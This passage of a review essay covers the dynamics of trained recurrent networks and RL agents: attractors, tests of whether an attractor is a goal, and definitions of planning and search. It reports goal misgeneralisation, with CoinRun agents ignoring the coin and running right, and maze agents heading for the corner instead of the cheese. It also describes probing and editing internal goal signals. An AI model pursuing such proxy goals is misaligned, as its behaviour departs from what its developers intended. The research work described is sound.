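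Sometimes the kind of attractor changes too. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025), networks held a short-term memory with either slow points or a limit cycle, depending on the task's structure and the learning rate. A trivial change to the task, such as adding a period after the response, could switch the mechanism. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, networks trained separately on the same task with the same loss function switched between rhythms in different ways.

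*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that a linear model could predict from the earlier networks. The later networks still solved standard tasks, but they kept track of the relevant information in patterns of activity that changed over time, rather than in fixed-point attractors or slow regions. Some of them did better than ordinary networks under difficult unfamiliar conditions. A task may therefore not require attractors, even if ordinary training usually produces them.

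### Training by reward

In most of these studies, the training algorithm compared the network's output with a correct answer. An agent that learns from reward gets much less information, so it may develop different dynamics. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained 250-unit networks in both ways on the same two decision tasks. In the harder task, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one to use, and must report its decision after a delay. The reward-based training used proximal policy optimisation, an actor-critic method. Both kinds of training stopped once a network reached 95% accuracy.

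The attractors were found by prolonging the stimulus until the activity settled. Networks with supervised training nearly always settled at a fixed point, but many reward-trained networks settled into quasi-periodic attractors, which are lasting oscillations that never repeat exactly. These oscillations were most common when the evidence was weak. Starting from a wider spread of initial weights made them much more common under reward training but hardly affected the supervised networks. The reward-trained networks still held their final choice at one of two fixed points, so the oscillations were part of how they represented the evidence before choosing.

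Networks with the same task and the same accuracy therefore had different attractors. What this implies about the algorithm depends on whether the networks use the oscillations. Kononov and colleagues think they do, because the oscillations appear mainly when the evidence is ambiguous and their emergence correlates with gains in performance. But they concede that the oscillations could be a by-product of training, and they leave the decisive experiment, disrupting the oscillations, to future work. The comparison also covers only one kind of task and one algorithm of each type.

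### Attractors that no output reads

It is easy to add attractors to a network without changing its behaviour. For example, the one-unit memory h′ = tanh(2h + x), with the sign of h as its output, has three fixed points and two attractors when x = 0. Adding a disconnected unit with the update u′ = tanh(2u) increases these to nine fixed points and four attractors, without changing the output for any input. With ten such units, the network has 177,147 fixed points and 2,048 attractors, but it still stores only one usable bit.

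The extra unit can also change the kind of attractor. If its weight is −2 instead of 2, the unit settles into a cycle, so the network loses its stable fixed points and has two cycles as its only attractors. The network still remembers exactly as it did before, but someone who looked only at the map would conclude that it remembers by oscillating. The oscillations that Kononov and colleagues found may contribute to the computation, but a map alone cannot show that they do.

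Relabelling states preserves the number of fixed points, so it cannot turn the original network into the enlarged one, which has nine. Godara and colleagues likewise note that systems that are not conjugate can still turn inputs into outputs in a similar way. A probe would not show whether the output depends on the extra unit either. If that unit also receives the input, with u′ = tanh(2u + x), and starts in the same state as h, it always equals h. A probe could then read the stored bit from u perfectly, although the output never depends on u.

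An intervention does distinguish the two units. If we move u from +0.957 to −0.957, it stays there but the output doesn't change, whereas moving h in the same way flips the output. Researchers should count an attractor as part of the mechanism only after showing that moving the state into another basin, or removing the attractor by changing weights, changes the behaviour as the map predicts. Sussillo and Barak's experiment with pulses of increasing size comes close to such a test, because the network changed its memory only when the pulse carried the state past the saddle.

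Editing a unit may also have no effect because the unit is a backup. Suppose the output is the sign of 2h + u. Flipping u alone changes nothing, because h outweighs it. But if a researcher sets h to zero, u determines the output. A researcher who edited only one unit at a time would wrongly dismiss u.

### Changing inputs

Hannagan found that a running network may never reach the attractors that a search with constant input finds. The same objection applies to the studies above, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues set all time-varying inputs to zero before searching, and Kononov and colleagues prolonged the stimulus.

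Part of the answer is to repeat the search for many inputs. Another is to separate what the network does by itself from what its input does to it. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, extend the DSA procedure by fitting two matrices:

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B w(t)

Here z is the expanded description of the state and w is that of the input. A captures the network's own dynamics and B captures the effect of the input, so systems can be compared on either one separately. The method was tested on simulated systems that combined two versions of A with two of B, with only 2 of each system's 20 dimensions recorded. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, it scored 0.94 at grouping systems by A and 0.83 at grouping them by B. The method without an input term scored 0.6 for A.

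They also applied the method to recurrent networks trained by deep reinforcement learning. High-performing networks had similar dynamics, while low-performing ones were more diverse. Training on reward can therefore produce good networks with similar dynamics, although the result doesn't establish that the shared dynamics cause the good performance. The equation also adds the effect of the input to that of the state. In the Sokoban network, the board also influences the gates, which multiply the old memory, so a single fixed A could at best approximate the network's dynamics. Researchers can, however, keep the input constant in Sokoban by showing the network the same board repeatedly without carrying out its moves.

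### Computation that never comes to rest

A network can finish its computation before its state settles. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a clear example. A linear network receives one pulse and has to output the pulse's size after a delay τ. Its output at any other time doesn't matter.

The solution with the smallest weights stores the pulse along a single direction in which activity hardly decays, much like a line attractor. A solution with very little total activity instead passes the signal along a chain of N directions, amplifying it at each link, so that it reaches the output direction at about the right time. Activity in each link decays at a rate of N/τ, where τ is the delay, so every eigenvalue gives a time constant of τ/N. With 100 links and a delay of 10 seconds, someone reading the eigenvalues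 would infer a memory of a tenth of a second. This network's only fixed point is zero, where it stores nothing, so even a correct fixed-point analysis would miss the mechanism.

Such chains need large weights, and Qian and Pehlevan found that the networks they optimised most strongly for low activity were also the most sensitive to noise. They also showed that gradient descent from small initial weights finds the persistent solution instead. This may help explain why fixed-point analysis has worked so well on trained networks, although the result concerns a linear network and one simple task. Nonlinear networks can also rely on transients. In *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020), the activity that carried a memory slowed down near slow points during the delay, but kept oscillating and reached a limit cycle only much later.

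Slow points and switching linear models cover some of these cases, but a more general approach is to study the path the state takes. Qian and Pehlevan ask how much the output at time τ would change if the state moved slightly in some direction at an earlier time t. This amounts to a very small intervention at every moment of the computation. It needs no fixed point, and researchers can compute it for a nonlinear network by differentiating through a recorded run.

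### Directions that a plot leaves out

Researchers usually plot hidden states along their first two or three principal components, the directions in which they vary most. In the chain, these directions mostly correspond to the last links, where the amplified signal is largest. The early links vary little, but a small push there has a large effect on the output because the network amplifies it along the way. As Qian and Pehlevan penalised high activity more strongly, the recurrent weights used more and more dimensions, but the effective number of dimensions in the activity stayed small.

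Comparisons of dynamics can have the same weakness. Ostrow and colleagues reduced each flip-flop network to its ten largest principal components before applying DSA, reasoning that the others held a negligible share of the variation. The reduction is probably harmless for a memory with eight resting states, but in an amplifying chain it could discard the directions that determine the output.

To avoid missing part of the computation, researchers can rank directions of network activity by their effect on later behaviour instead of by their variance, and test low-variance directions too. This is especially important when looking for plans. A network that represents a whole future path at once needs separate dimensions for many steps, so a plot of two or three components will usually leave out most of the path.

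## Whether an attractor is a goal

A Sokoban agent partly determines what it sees next, because every move changes the board. A fixed-point search holds the input constant, which removes this influence. We have to study an agent together with its environment to find out where it is heading.

### Agent and environment as one system

Take an agent on a line that stores its position s in its hidden state h, then moves towards 0 by k times the stored value:

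h(t+1) = s(t)

s(t+1) = s(t) − k · h(t+1)

If we hold the agent at s = 3, its hidden state goes to 3 in one step and stays there. This resting state encodes where the agent is, but not where it would go. Once we let the agent move, each step multiplies its position by 1 − k. With k = 0.5, the agent halves its distance from 0 at each step, so it approaches 0 from any start. With k = 2.5, it overshoots 0 and lands farther away each time. A fixed-point search on the network gives the same result for both values of k, because k only affects how the hidden state becomes an action.

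In general, the object to study is the joint state (s, h), where s is the state of the environment. The network updates h from its observation of s, and the environment updates s from the action that the network reads out of h. A closed-loop attractor is an attractor of this joint system. The joint system also matters in training. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) found that the eigenvalues of the coupled system revealed the stages of learning, and that the network's eigenvalues alone were not enough.

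People use the word "attractor" for three different things. The first is a resting state of the network with its input frozen, such as h = 3 for the network on the line. The second is an attractor of the joint system, such as (0, 0) when k is 0.5. The third is an outcome that an agent prefers, which people sometimes call an attractor even though the agent can fail to reach it. For example, a mouse stuck behind a wall may be trying to reach the cheese while the joint system rests in a state where the mouse never gets any.

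*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) computes closed-loop attractors exactly for grid-world policies that receive a target square as part of their input. From every square, the procedure follows the policy's highest-rated move until a square repeats. The agent ends up at the target, stuck at some other square, or going round a loop of squares, and the last two are failures. In a deterministic world with finitely many states, every deterministic policy, even an untrained one, must end up in some attractor, so the existence of an attractor is not evidence of a goal.

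### Loops in trained agents

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, looked for closed-loop attractors in a wide range of recurrent agents. Some agents walked through random 10 by 10 mazes and saw only the 3 by 3 block of squares around them. Others played arcade-style games with randomly generated levels from the Procgen set, including CoinRun, Jumper and Heist. The networks were plain recurrent networks, GRUs (a gated design simpler than the LSTM) and Mamba, a newer design that also carries a memory. Training used either proximal policy optimisation or evolution strategies, which try many random variations of the weights and shift the weights towards those that score well.

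Each agent played the same level several times in a row. The environment reset after each episode, but the hidden state carried over, so the agent could use what it had found out. After a few episodes the agent usually repeated one route, and its hidden state traced a closed loop once per episode. The start and end of each loop differed by only about 10⁻⁵ across all the hidden units, so the loops were not an artefact of plotting just two or three dimensions.

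A closed loop need not attract anything. To test for attraction, Li and colleagues ran a second copy of the system from a slightly displaced state and tracked the distance δ between the two copies. Their finite-time Lyapunov indicator is the average rate at which this distance grows:

λ = average over K steps of log(δ(t+1) / δ(t))

A negative value means that the copies approach each other. With K = 1,000, the values were mostly negative for a trained GRU in the mazes and for both a trained GRU and a trained Mamba in Jumper. Networks with random weights had positive values. In most games, the hidden state also returned to its loop after larger disturbances to either the environment or the hidden state itself. The return took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies or prey move by themselves, so the agent rarely sees the same sequence twice.

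Li and colleagues attribute the loops to the resets. Each reset returns the agent to the start, so it keeps seeing nearly the same sequence of observations, which gives the network a nearly periodic input. Suppose that each update multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most c, where c is below 1. An episode of T steps then multiplies the distance by at most cᵀ, so only one hidden state can return to itself after a full episode, and all others converge on its loop.

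A network can have an attracting loop without training or a goal. The unit h′ = 0.5h + x, given an input that alternates between 1 and 0, ends up alternating between about 1.33 and 0.67 from any starting value, yet it takes no actions. The loops in the trained agents may likewise arise because the influence of earlier states fades and the input repeats. If so, their period reflects the training schedule more than any purpose.

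The evidence that the trained networks meet the condition is also incomplete. The proof requires every step to shrink distances. Along one maze agent's loop, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian indicated decay at all 50 points, but distances can grow before they decay even when the eigenvalues indicate decay.

Li and colleagues argue that the resets are not a full explanation. They recorded the observations from one route, fed them repeatedly to the network starting from 100,000 random hidden states, and checked which of the resulting loops produced the recorded actions. Most did not, so a real agent in one of those loops would have left the route. The matching loops formed a few tight clusters, and random networks had none. A trained agent's loop therefore sustains itself, because its actions produce the observations that keep it going. This is an effect of learning, but an agent that had only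 memorised a list of turns would pass the same check.

Their best evidence that the hidden state matters comes from an intervention on a maze agent. The agent typically needed about 250 steps to settle on its route when it started with an empty memory, and about 50 when it started with a hidden state taken from a finished loop. It still needed about 50 when they kept only the components that correlated best with the route's shape and randomised the rest, but it needed about 250 again when they randomised only those components. The hidden state thus contains something the agent uses to find its way. This could be the goal's location, a map or a list of turns, and moving the goal after the transfer would help to distinguish these possibilities.

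### Attractors that form before there is a goal

In *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, Xu and Barak (2020) trained navigation networks in two stages, which makes it easier to see what the attractors are for. The agent moves in a 15 by 15 arena, sees only the eight squares around it, and has to find a reward at whichever of two places a context signal indicates.

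In the first stage, the agent wandered at random without reward while the network learned to output the agent's position, the last wall it had touched, or a mixture of the two. Xu and Barak then froze the internal connections and trained only the output weights so that the agent would find the reward.

Networks that had mainly learned to report position had a continuous sheet of slow points, along which position varied smoothly. Those that had mainly learned to report walls had four separate slow points, one for each wall. Networks that skipped this first stage had no slow points, and some of them still did reasonably well. The position networks were better at getting around obstacles that appeared in random places, and the wall networks were better when the arena changed size.

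Reward cannot have shaped these four attractors, because the connections that produce them were fixed before the agent received any. The attractors determine what the agent can remember, and so which strategies work for it, but they do not represent four destinations.

### The argument from attractor to goal

Getting from an attractor to a goal takes at least four premises:

1. The joint system moves from many starting states to a small set of end states, and still does so after disturbances.
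2. The agent's actions bring this about, and the environment would not have done so by itself.
3. The outcome we name is the one that the behaviour follows, rather than another that happens to coincide with it.
4. Something inside the agent represents this outcome and guides its actions.

*The ground of optimization*, by Alex Flint, defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve from a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, towards a smaller target set, and continues to do so despite disturbances. This definition covers the first premise. Flint treats the agent and its environment as one system and notes that the definition is close to that of a dynamical system with attractors. Goal-directed agents are only a subset of optimising systems on this account, so the definition alone does not support the conclusion that an agent has a goal.

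Flint accepts that a ball in a bowl qualifies as an optimising system and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier would stop the ball, whereas a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. *Defining optimization*, a list of hard cases from the research group Dovetail, also accepts that attractors represent optimisers and treats agents as the more interesting class.

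Others would exclude the ball. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen equates goal-directedness with convergence to an attractor, but only in systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) objects that this rules out the creatures of Lenia, a simulated world with no explicit energy variable, and suggests grading systems by the complexity of their attractor landscapes instead. But complexity is a poor guide to goal-directedness in trained networks, because a few disconnected units can add thousands of attractors without affecting behaviour.

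The ball has no part that steers. The same can be true of an agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a grid with a black hole that swallows it whichever way it goes. The mouse's behaviour fits the goal of reaching the black hole perfectly, but so does random behaviour. Replacing the agent with one that moves at random is therefore a useful check on the second premise.

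The bottle cap, which Hubinger and colleagues do not count as an optimizer because it runs no search, also fails Flint's definition. Its target set is no smaller than its basin, and a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A satellite also fails, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit for good. The essay wrongly lists a satellite as a limit cycle, which would attract the states around it. Because an orbit can be closed without attracting nearby states, Li and colleagues needed disturbances as well as closed loops.

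A thermostat comes closer to having a goal. It brings a room to about 20 °C from a hot or cold start, and again after someone opens a window. Without it, the room would drift towards the outdoor temperature. Its dial represents the outcome, and turning the dial moves the attractor. Flint calls this property retargetability, meaning that a very small change produces an equally robust system with a different target.

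Whether an attractor amounts to a goal is disputed. *A Matter of Time* (2026) holds that a system can return to an attractor without any anticipation, and that agency in the strong sense requires responding to what has not happened yet. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), every system with inputs and outputs can be described as goal-directed, and which descriptions count as meaningful depends on an arbitrary reference point. We can say a thermostat has a goal in a thin sense, because this correctly predicts what happens when someone turns the dial, even though the thermostat does not plan.

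**A reflex policy** is the hardest case for the argument. One example is a table that lists, for every square of one maze, the next move on the shortest path to the cheese. An agent that follows the table reaches the cheese from any square, even if we move the agent to another square along the way. It satisfies Flint's definition, and a random agent would do much worse. But nothing in the table refers to the cheese. If we move the cheese, the agent still walks to the old square, and if we block a corridor on its route, it pushes against the new wall forever. To give it a new target, we would have to rewrite many entries.

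To predict what an agent will do in a new situation, we need to know whether the agent itself uses the location of the cheese. The table does not use it. One could say that the table has the goal implicitly, since somebody built it to reach the cheese, but that goal explains how the table came about, and predictions based on it are wrong as soon as the cheese moves.

The absence of a broad basin doesn't reliably show the absence of planning either. In a comment on Flint's essay, John Wentworth objected that the definition requires a process in time, while a program may find an optimum in one step by algebra. Similarly, an agent might plan a complete route at the start and then follow it blindly. One push would throw it off course, so the joint system would have no broad basin even though the agent had planned.

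### One attractor, several goals

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Every successful episode ended in the same place, so the behaviour fitted at least three goals: get the coin, reach the wall, or keep going right.

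When the coin was placed randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles competently. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Hubinger and colleagues had imagined it earlier in their maze with red doors.

An agent that ignores the coin could be heading for the wall or just going right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. The critic's reward estimates, however, were highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin had no discernible effect on them. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies, so inferring the agent's goal from its critic would have led to the wrong prediction of its behaviour.

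Success rates can also mislead. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from an interest in coins.

More varied training separates the candidate goals before the agent settles on one. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later handle coins placed anywhere.

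Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure goal pursuit from behaviour alone, in a small grid world. They calculated how probable a path was if the agent was heading for some square, averaged over all possible squares, and compared this with how probable it was if the agent was following an arbitrary fixed policy, averaged over many policies. This gave a 0.9999 probability that a policy that kept walking to the goal's old position was an agent with a goal, and a 0.07 probability for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere.

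However, the memorised route got this low score only after the starting square was moved. With the original start and goal, the successful path scored 0.9999, and a memorised route scores the same there. The measure is therefore only as good as the situations in which the agent is tested. It also requires too much computation in large environments.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more general objection. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, all of it or part of it, now or later. However many situations we test, a slightly more specific goal will fit them just as well, so they conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. This is a good reason not to claim to have found *the* goal of a network. But experiments can still distinguish between particular candidates that predict different behaviour, as the permeable-wall experiment did.

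### Moving the goal and editing its signal

A better test than looking for attractors is to change the obstacles and the candidate goals separately, and then to intervene inside the network:

1. List the candidate goals and what each predicts.
2. Move the obstacles and leave the candidates where they are. An agent that pursues one of them should find another way, while a memorised route breaks down.
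3. Move the candidates apart and leave the obstacles alone, to see which candidate the agent follows. Compare it with an agent that cannot see the candidate, since it may get there by accident.
4. Find an internal signal that tracks the candidate. Edit it without changing the observation, and predict where the agent will go.
5. Make control edits of similar size, which should not redirect the agent in the same way.

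Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did most of this with a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 region at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right. Three measures of distance were enough to predict which it would do in 82.4% of about 5,000 mazes, while always guessing the cheese would have been right in 71.4%. The network therefore seems to have several goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

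About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels are active at the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of these 11 with activations from another maze. They then checked whether the most probable move changed at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not only, through the cheese location they encode.

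They then set one of the 32,768 activations in that layer to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer to places far from the path to the top-right corner. To measure how well the edits steered the agent, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the path to the chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it.

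Editing the cheese channels is probably more like warming a thermostat's sensor than turning down its dial. Either would make the room colder, but turning down the dial changes the target, while warming the sensor only gives the thermostat a false reading. The edit shows that the network steers by the location of the cheese, which is strong evidence that it seeks cheese in those mazes, but it does not make the network seek something else. Consistent with this reading, another experiment found that subtracting the difference the cheese makes to the activations often had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

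The maze network is convolutional and has no memory, so it has no hidden state that could settle into an attractor. A network can therefore have an internal signal that guides it to a goal without having an internal attractor. Conversely, Xu and Barak's networks had attractors before they had a goal. The test is harder to repeat on a recurrent policy because the next update may restore the old signal from the unchanged observation, in which case the edit may have to be repeated at every step.

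### Reading goals from inside a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to judge goal-directedness by what an agent represents as well as by what it does. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through grids written out as text. The prompt gave the goal's location, so they tested how well the model represented and pursued a known goal.

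They first varied the grids and found that rotating or reflecting them, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference to performance. But the model also moved towards objects that only looked like goals. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A small nonlinear probe identified about 70 to 75% of squares correctly. It usually found the goal, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the reconstructed one. They take this as a sign that many failures come from an imprecise map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

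That is plausible, and behaviour alone could not have revealed the distinction. But with only four possible moves, some of these matches will be due to chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid (about 87%, averaged over the grid sizes) slightly better than the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction is at best a rough version of what the model uses.

The interventions were less successful. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the part of the text that describes the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing activations in a single layer had no effect at the positions where the probes could decode the map, so it is still unclear whether the model uses the goal location encoded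 there to choose its move.

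## What counts as a plan, as planning and as search

An agent can use its goal's location to choose each action without ever working out a route. Having a goal therefore doesn't show that an agent plans, and whether it does depends partly on how we define planning.

### Planning with a world model

In reinforcement learning, planning has traditionally meant using a model of the environment, such as the one MuZero learns. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) describes this as reversible access to the environment's dynamics. The agent can try an action in the model, then go back and try another, which it usually can't do in the real environment. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) reserves "planning" for building imagined trajectories with a learned or given model.

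Decision-time planning uses the model to select an action, while background planning uses it to improve the policy. An agent trained by background planning may have no plan to detect. In one experiment, Hamrick and colleagues had a version of MuZero search deeply only when computing its training targets. It took its moves straight from its policy network, so it did no planning when it acted. On a scale from random play (0%) to the full MuZero (100%), its median score was 68.5%, compared with 46.7% for a version that searched only one step ahead when computing its targets.

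The dispute about the Sokoban network concerns decision-time planning. The network has no built-in world model, so under the traditional definition it would not count as planning, whatever it computed internally. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses a separate category for such cases. Explicit planning agents use a simulator or a learned world model, implicit planning agents lack one but behave as if they plan, and non-planning agents neither use one nor behave as if they plan. These labels are based on an agent's design and behaviour, so we can't use them to determine what an implicit planner computes.

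### Definitions without a built-in model

Bush and colleagues drop the requirement for an explicit model. They define plans as sequences of potential future actions, and an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences, by whatever method.
3. The plans influence its actions.

They consider this very similar to the classical AI definition, where planning is a search for actions that lead from the current state to a goal state. They also compare it to Mattar and Lengyel's definition from neuroscience, where planning means selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are. But that definition seems to me broader than the comparison suggests, because an agent could look up the desirability of each outcome without forming a sequence of actions.

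Taufeeque and colleagues, in their 2024 study, separate three things that these definitions run together:

- A **plan** is a sequence of future actions.
- A plan is **causally represented** if a simple model m, such as a linear probe, passes two tests. Given the current hidden state z(t) and a hypothetical later state of the environment s(k), it must predict the later action, so that a(k) ≈ m(z(t), s(k)). And when researchers change z(t), the agent's later actions must change to match the new reading.
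- **Search** means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value.

A network can have a plan without searching. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network they studied does not search, while Bush and colleagues describe a process resembling bidirectional search in theirs. The two groups disagree partly because they use the word "search" differently. Both saw their networks revise plans, but Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for signs that the network held rival plans at the same time and compared the plans' values.

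A plan also need not specify when each action will happen. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict which action their agent would take one to ten steps later, and these did only slightly better on the hidden state than on the raw board. The probes that worked well predicted what would happen next at a given square, regardless of when. The formula above allows for this because m also takes the later state s(k) as input.

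### Six agents in one maze

A small maze with two rows of three squares shows where the definitions differ. The top row is S, A and G, and the bottom row is B, C and D. A wall separates A from C, so the squares form a ring. The agent starts at S and the food is at G. The short route is right, right, and the long one is down, right, right, up. We can make three changes, one at a time: start the agent at D, move the food to C, or close the passage between A and G.

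A reflex policy stores a table in its weights, with one move for each square. Like the table for the cheese maze, it still works from a new starting square but fails if the food moves or a passage closes. This is not planning under any of the definitions. The policy passes the prediction test for a causally represented plan, because a probe given the agent's later square can predict the move there by copying the table. It fails the causal test, because editing the hidden state doesn't change the table. If the network copied the table into its hidden state at the start of each game, it would pass both tests, so a causally represented plan can be a set of reflexes stored in the hidden state.

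An agent with a memorised route stores the list "right, right" in its hidden state. It fails after all three changes. It still has a causally represented plan, because we can read the list and because changing it to "down, right" makes the agent go to C. By Bush and colleagues' definition, the agent does not plan, because it never evaluates the list.

The next agent stores a value for each square, equal to 0.9 to the power of the number of moves to the food. G has 1, A and D have 0.9, S and C have 0.81, and B has 0.73. The agent always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value. It copes with the new start but ignores the moved food until it has relearned its values. If the passage closes, it goes from S to A, finds only S open, returns, and repeats this forever. It chooses moves by the desirability of their outcomes, so it arguably meets Mattar and Lengyel's definition. It also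 needs a one-step world model, because it must know which square each move leads to, but its plans are never longer than one move.

The successor representation stores predictions about places instead of values. For each pair of squares, M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ from s, with later visits discounted. The value of a square is then

V(s) = sum over s′ of M(s, s′) · r(s′)

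where r(s′) is the reward at s′. Suppose the agent learned M by wandering at random with a discount of 0.9. M is then 1.77 for squares one move apart, 1.34 for two and 1.20 for three. When the food moves to C, the value of B becomes 1.77 and that of A becomes 1.20, so the agent immediately goes down. When the passage closes, M still treats A and G as neighbours, and the agent shuttles between S and A.

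This agent predicts consequences many steps ahead, but only as totals, with no order or route. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) found that such agents could handle a goal that changed between trials but did poorly when rewards changed within a trial. A probe could still decode the agent's likely later locations from M, even though the agent has no plan to go to them.

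An agent that samples imagined routes has a model of the maze. From S it might simulate "right, right" and "down, right, right, up", and choose the shortest route that reaches the food. It can handle all three changes if its model includes them. It plans under every definition, and it also searches. However, it may keep only the first move of that route and simulate again at the next square, in which case its hidden state contains no plan for the later moves.

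MuZero also searches again at every step, so it may abandon the route it simulated most often. But *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* found that a predictor given this route got all of MuZero's next five Sokoban moves right in 87% of cases, compared with 40% without it.

The last agent is a network that settles on a whole path, such as the spacetime attractor of Jensen, Doohan and colleagues. It has separate neurons for being at A after one move and being at G after two, and neurons whose positions fit on the same path excite each other. These connections act as its world model. Paths compete as the network settles, but the network does not have to score them one by one. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues contrast this with sequential search.

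| Agent | Uses a world model to act | Forms, evaluates and follows plans | Has a causally represented plan | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex policy | No | No | No | No |
| Memorised route | No | No, it evaluates nothing | Yes | No |
| Stored value map | One step at most | One move at most | No, if the map is in the weights | No |
| Successor representation | Predicts visits, not single steps | No, it forms no sequence | No, if M is in the weights | No |
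| Sampled imagined routes | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the route | Yes |
| Network that settles on a path | Yes, in its connections | Yes, if competition counts as evaluation | Yes | Disputed |

The definitions disagree most about two kinds of agent. One follows a memorised route, so it has a plan but does no planning. The other plans by simulating routes, then discards them. Behaviour alone would not settle these cases. A reflex table would pass all three tests in this maze with 210 entries, one for every combination of agent square, food square and closed passage.

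### A recurrent network that chooses when to plan

In *Learning model-based planning from scratch*, Pascanu, Li and colleagues (2017) built an early agent that could take a variable number of imagined steps before each real one. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) gave a recurrent network a similar ability and compared it with people and rats. The ability to plan was built into this network, and training only had to teach it when to plan.

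The task was a 4 by 4 maze with a hidden reward. Whenever the agent found the reward, it reappeared at a random square and had to find its way back, as often as possible in 20 seconds. At each step, the network of 100 gated recurrent units could either move, which took 400 milliseconds of this time, or perform a "rollout", which took 120. A rollout works as follows:

1. The network samples a move from its own policy.
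2. A learned world model predicts the square that this move leads to.
3. The two steps repeat for up to eight moves, or until the simulated route reaches the predicted goal.
4. The network returns to its real position and earlier hidden state. It receives the simulated moves as extra input, along with whether they reached the goal.

After training, the network used rollouts on about 30% of its steps. When Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar forced it to perform more rollouts, it needed fewer moves to return to the goal, with further gains up to at least 15 rollouts. The benefit was much weaker when they withheld the rollouts' results from the network, so it did not come mainly from extra processing time. The network also earned less reward when it performed the same number of rollouts at random moments.

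Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar then compared successful and unsuccessful rollouts from the same position and hidden state. Successful rollouts made the network more likely to take the rollout's first move, and unsuccessful ones made it less likely. The network therefore forms plans, evaluates them and acts on the result, as Bush and colleagues require. It is less clear whether the network also searches in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense. Jensen and colleagues did not test whether it remembers several routes and selects the best, but they expect that each rollout instead improves the hidden state a little.

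The 94 people who did the same task thought longest when they were far from the goal or had just reappeared somewhere new. The network performed more rollouts in the same situations. Its probability of starting a rollout had a correlation of 0.186 with human thinking time, which fell to 0.070 after accounting for distance to the goal. Distance alone had a correlation of 0.272 with thinking time. The network's rollout probability therefore explains only a little of the variation in thinking time beyond the effect of distance.

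The comparison with rats concerns hippocampal replay, in which brain cells that represent places become active in sequence, usually while the animal is standing still, as if it were moving along a path. In recordings from rats in a changing maze, replayed paths avoided walls and passed through the goal more often than chance. Rats were also more likely to take the first replayed step if the path led to the goal without crossing a wall, but this difference was not significant on trials where the rats did not know where the reward was. When a rat replayed several paths in a row, the later ones were more likely to reach the goal.

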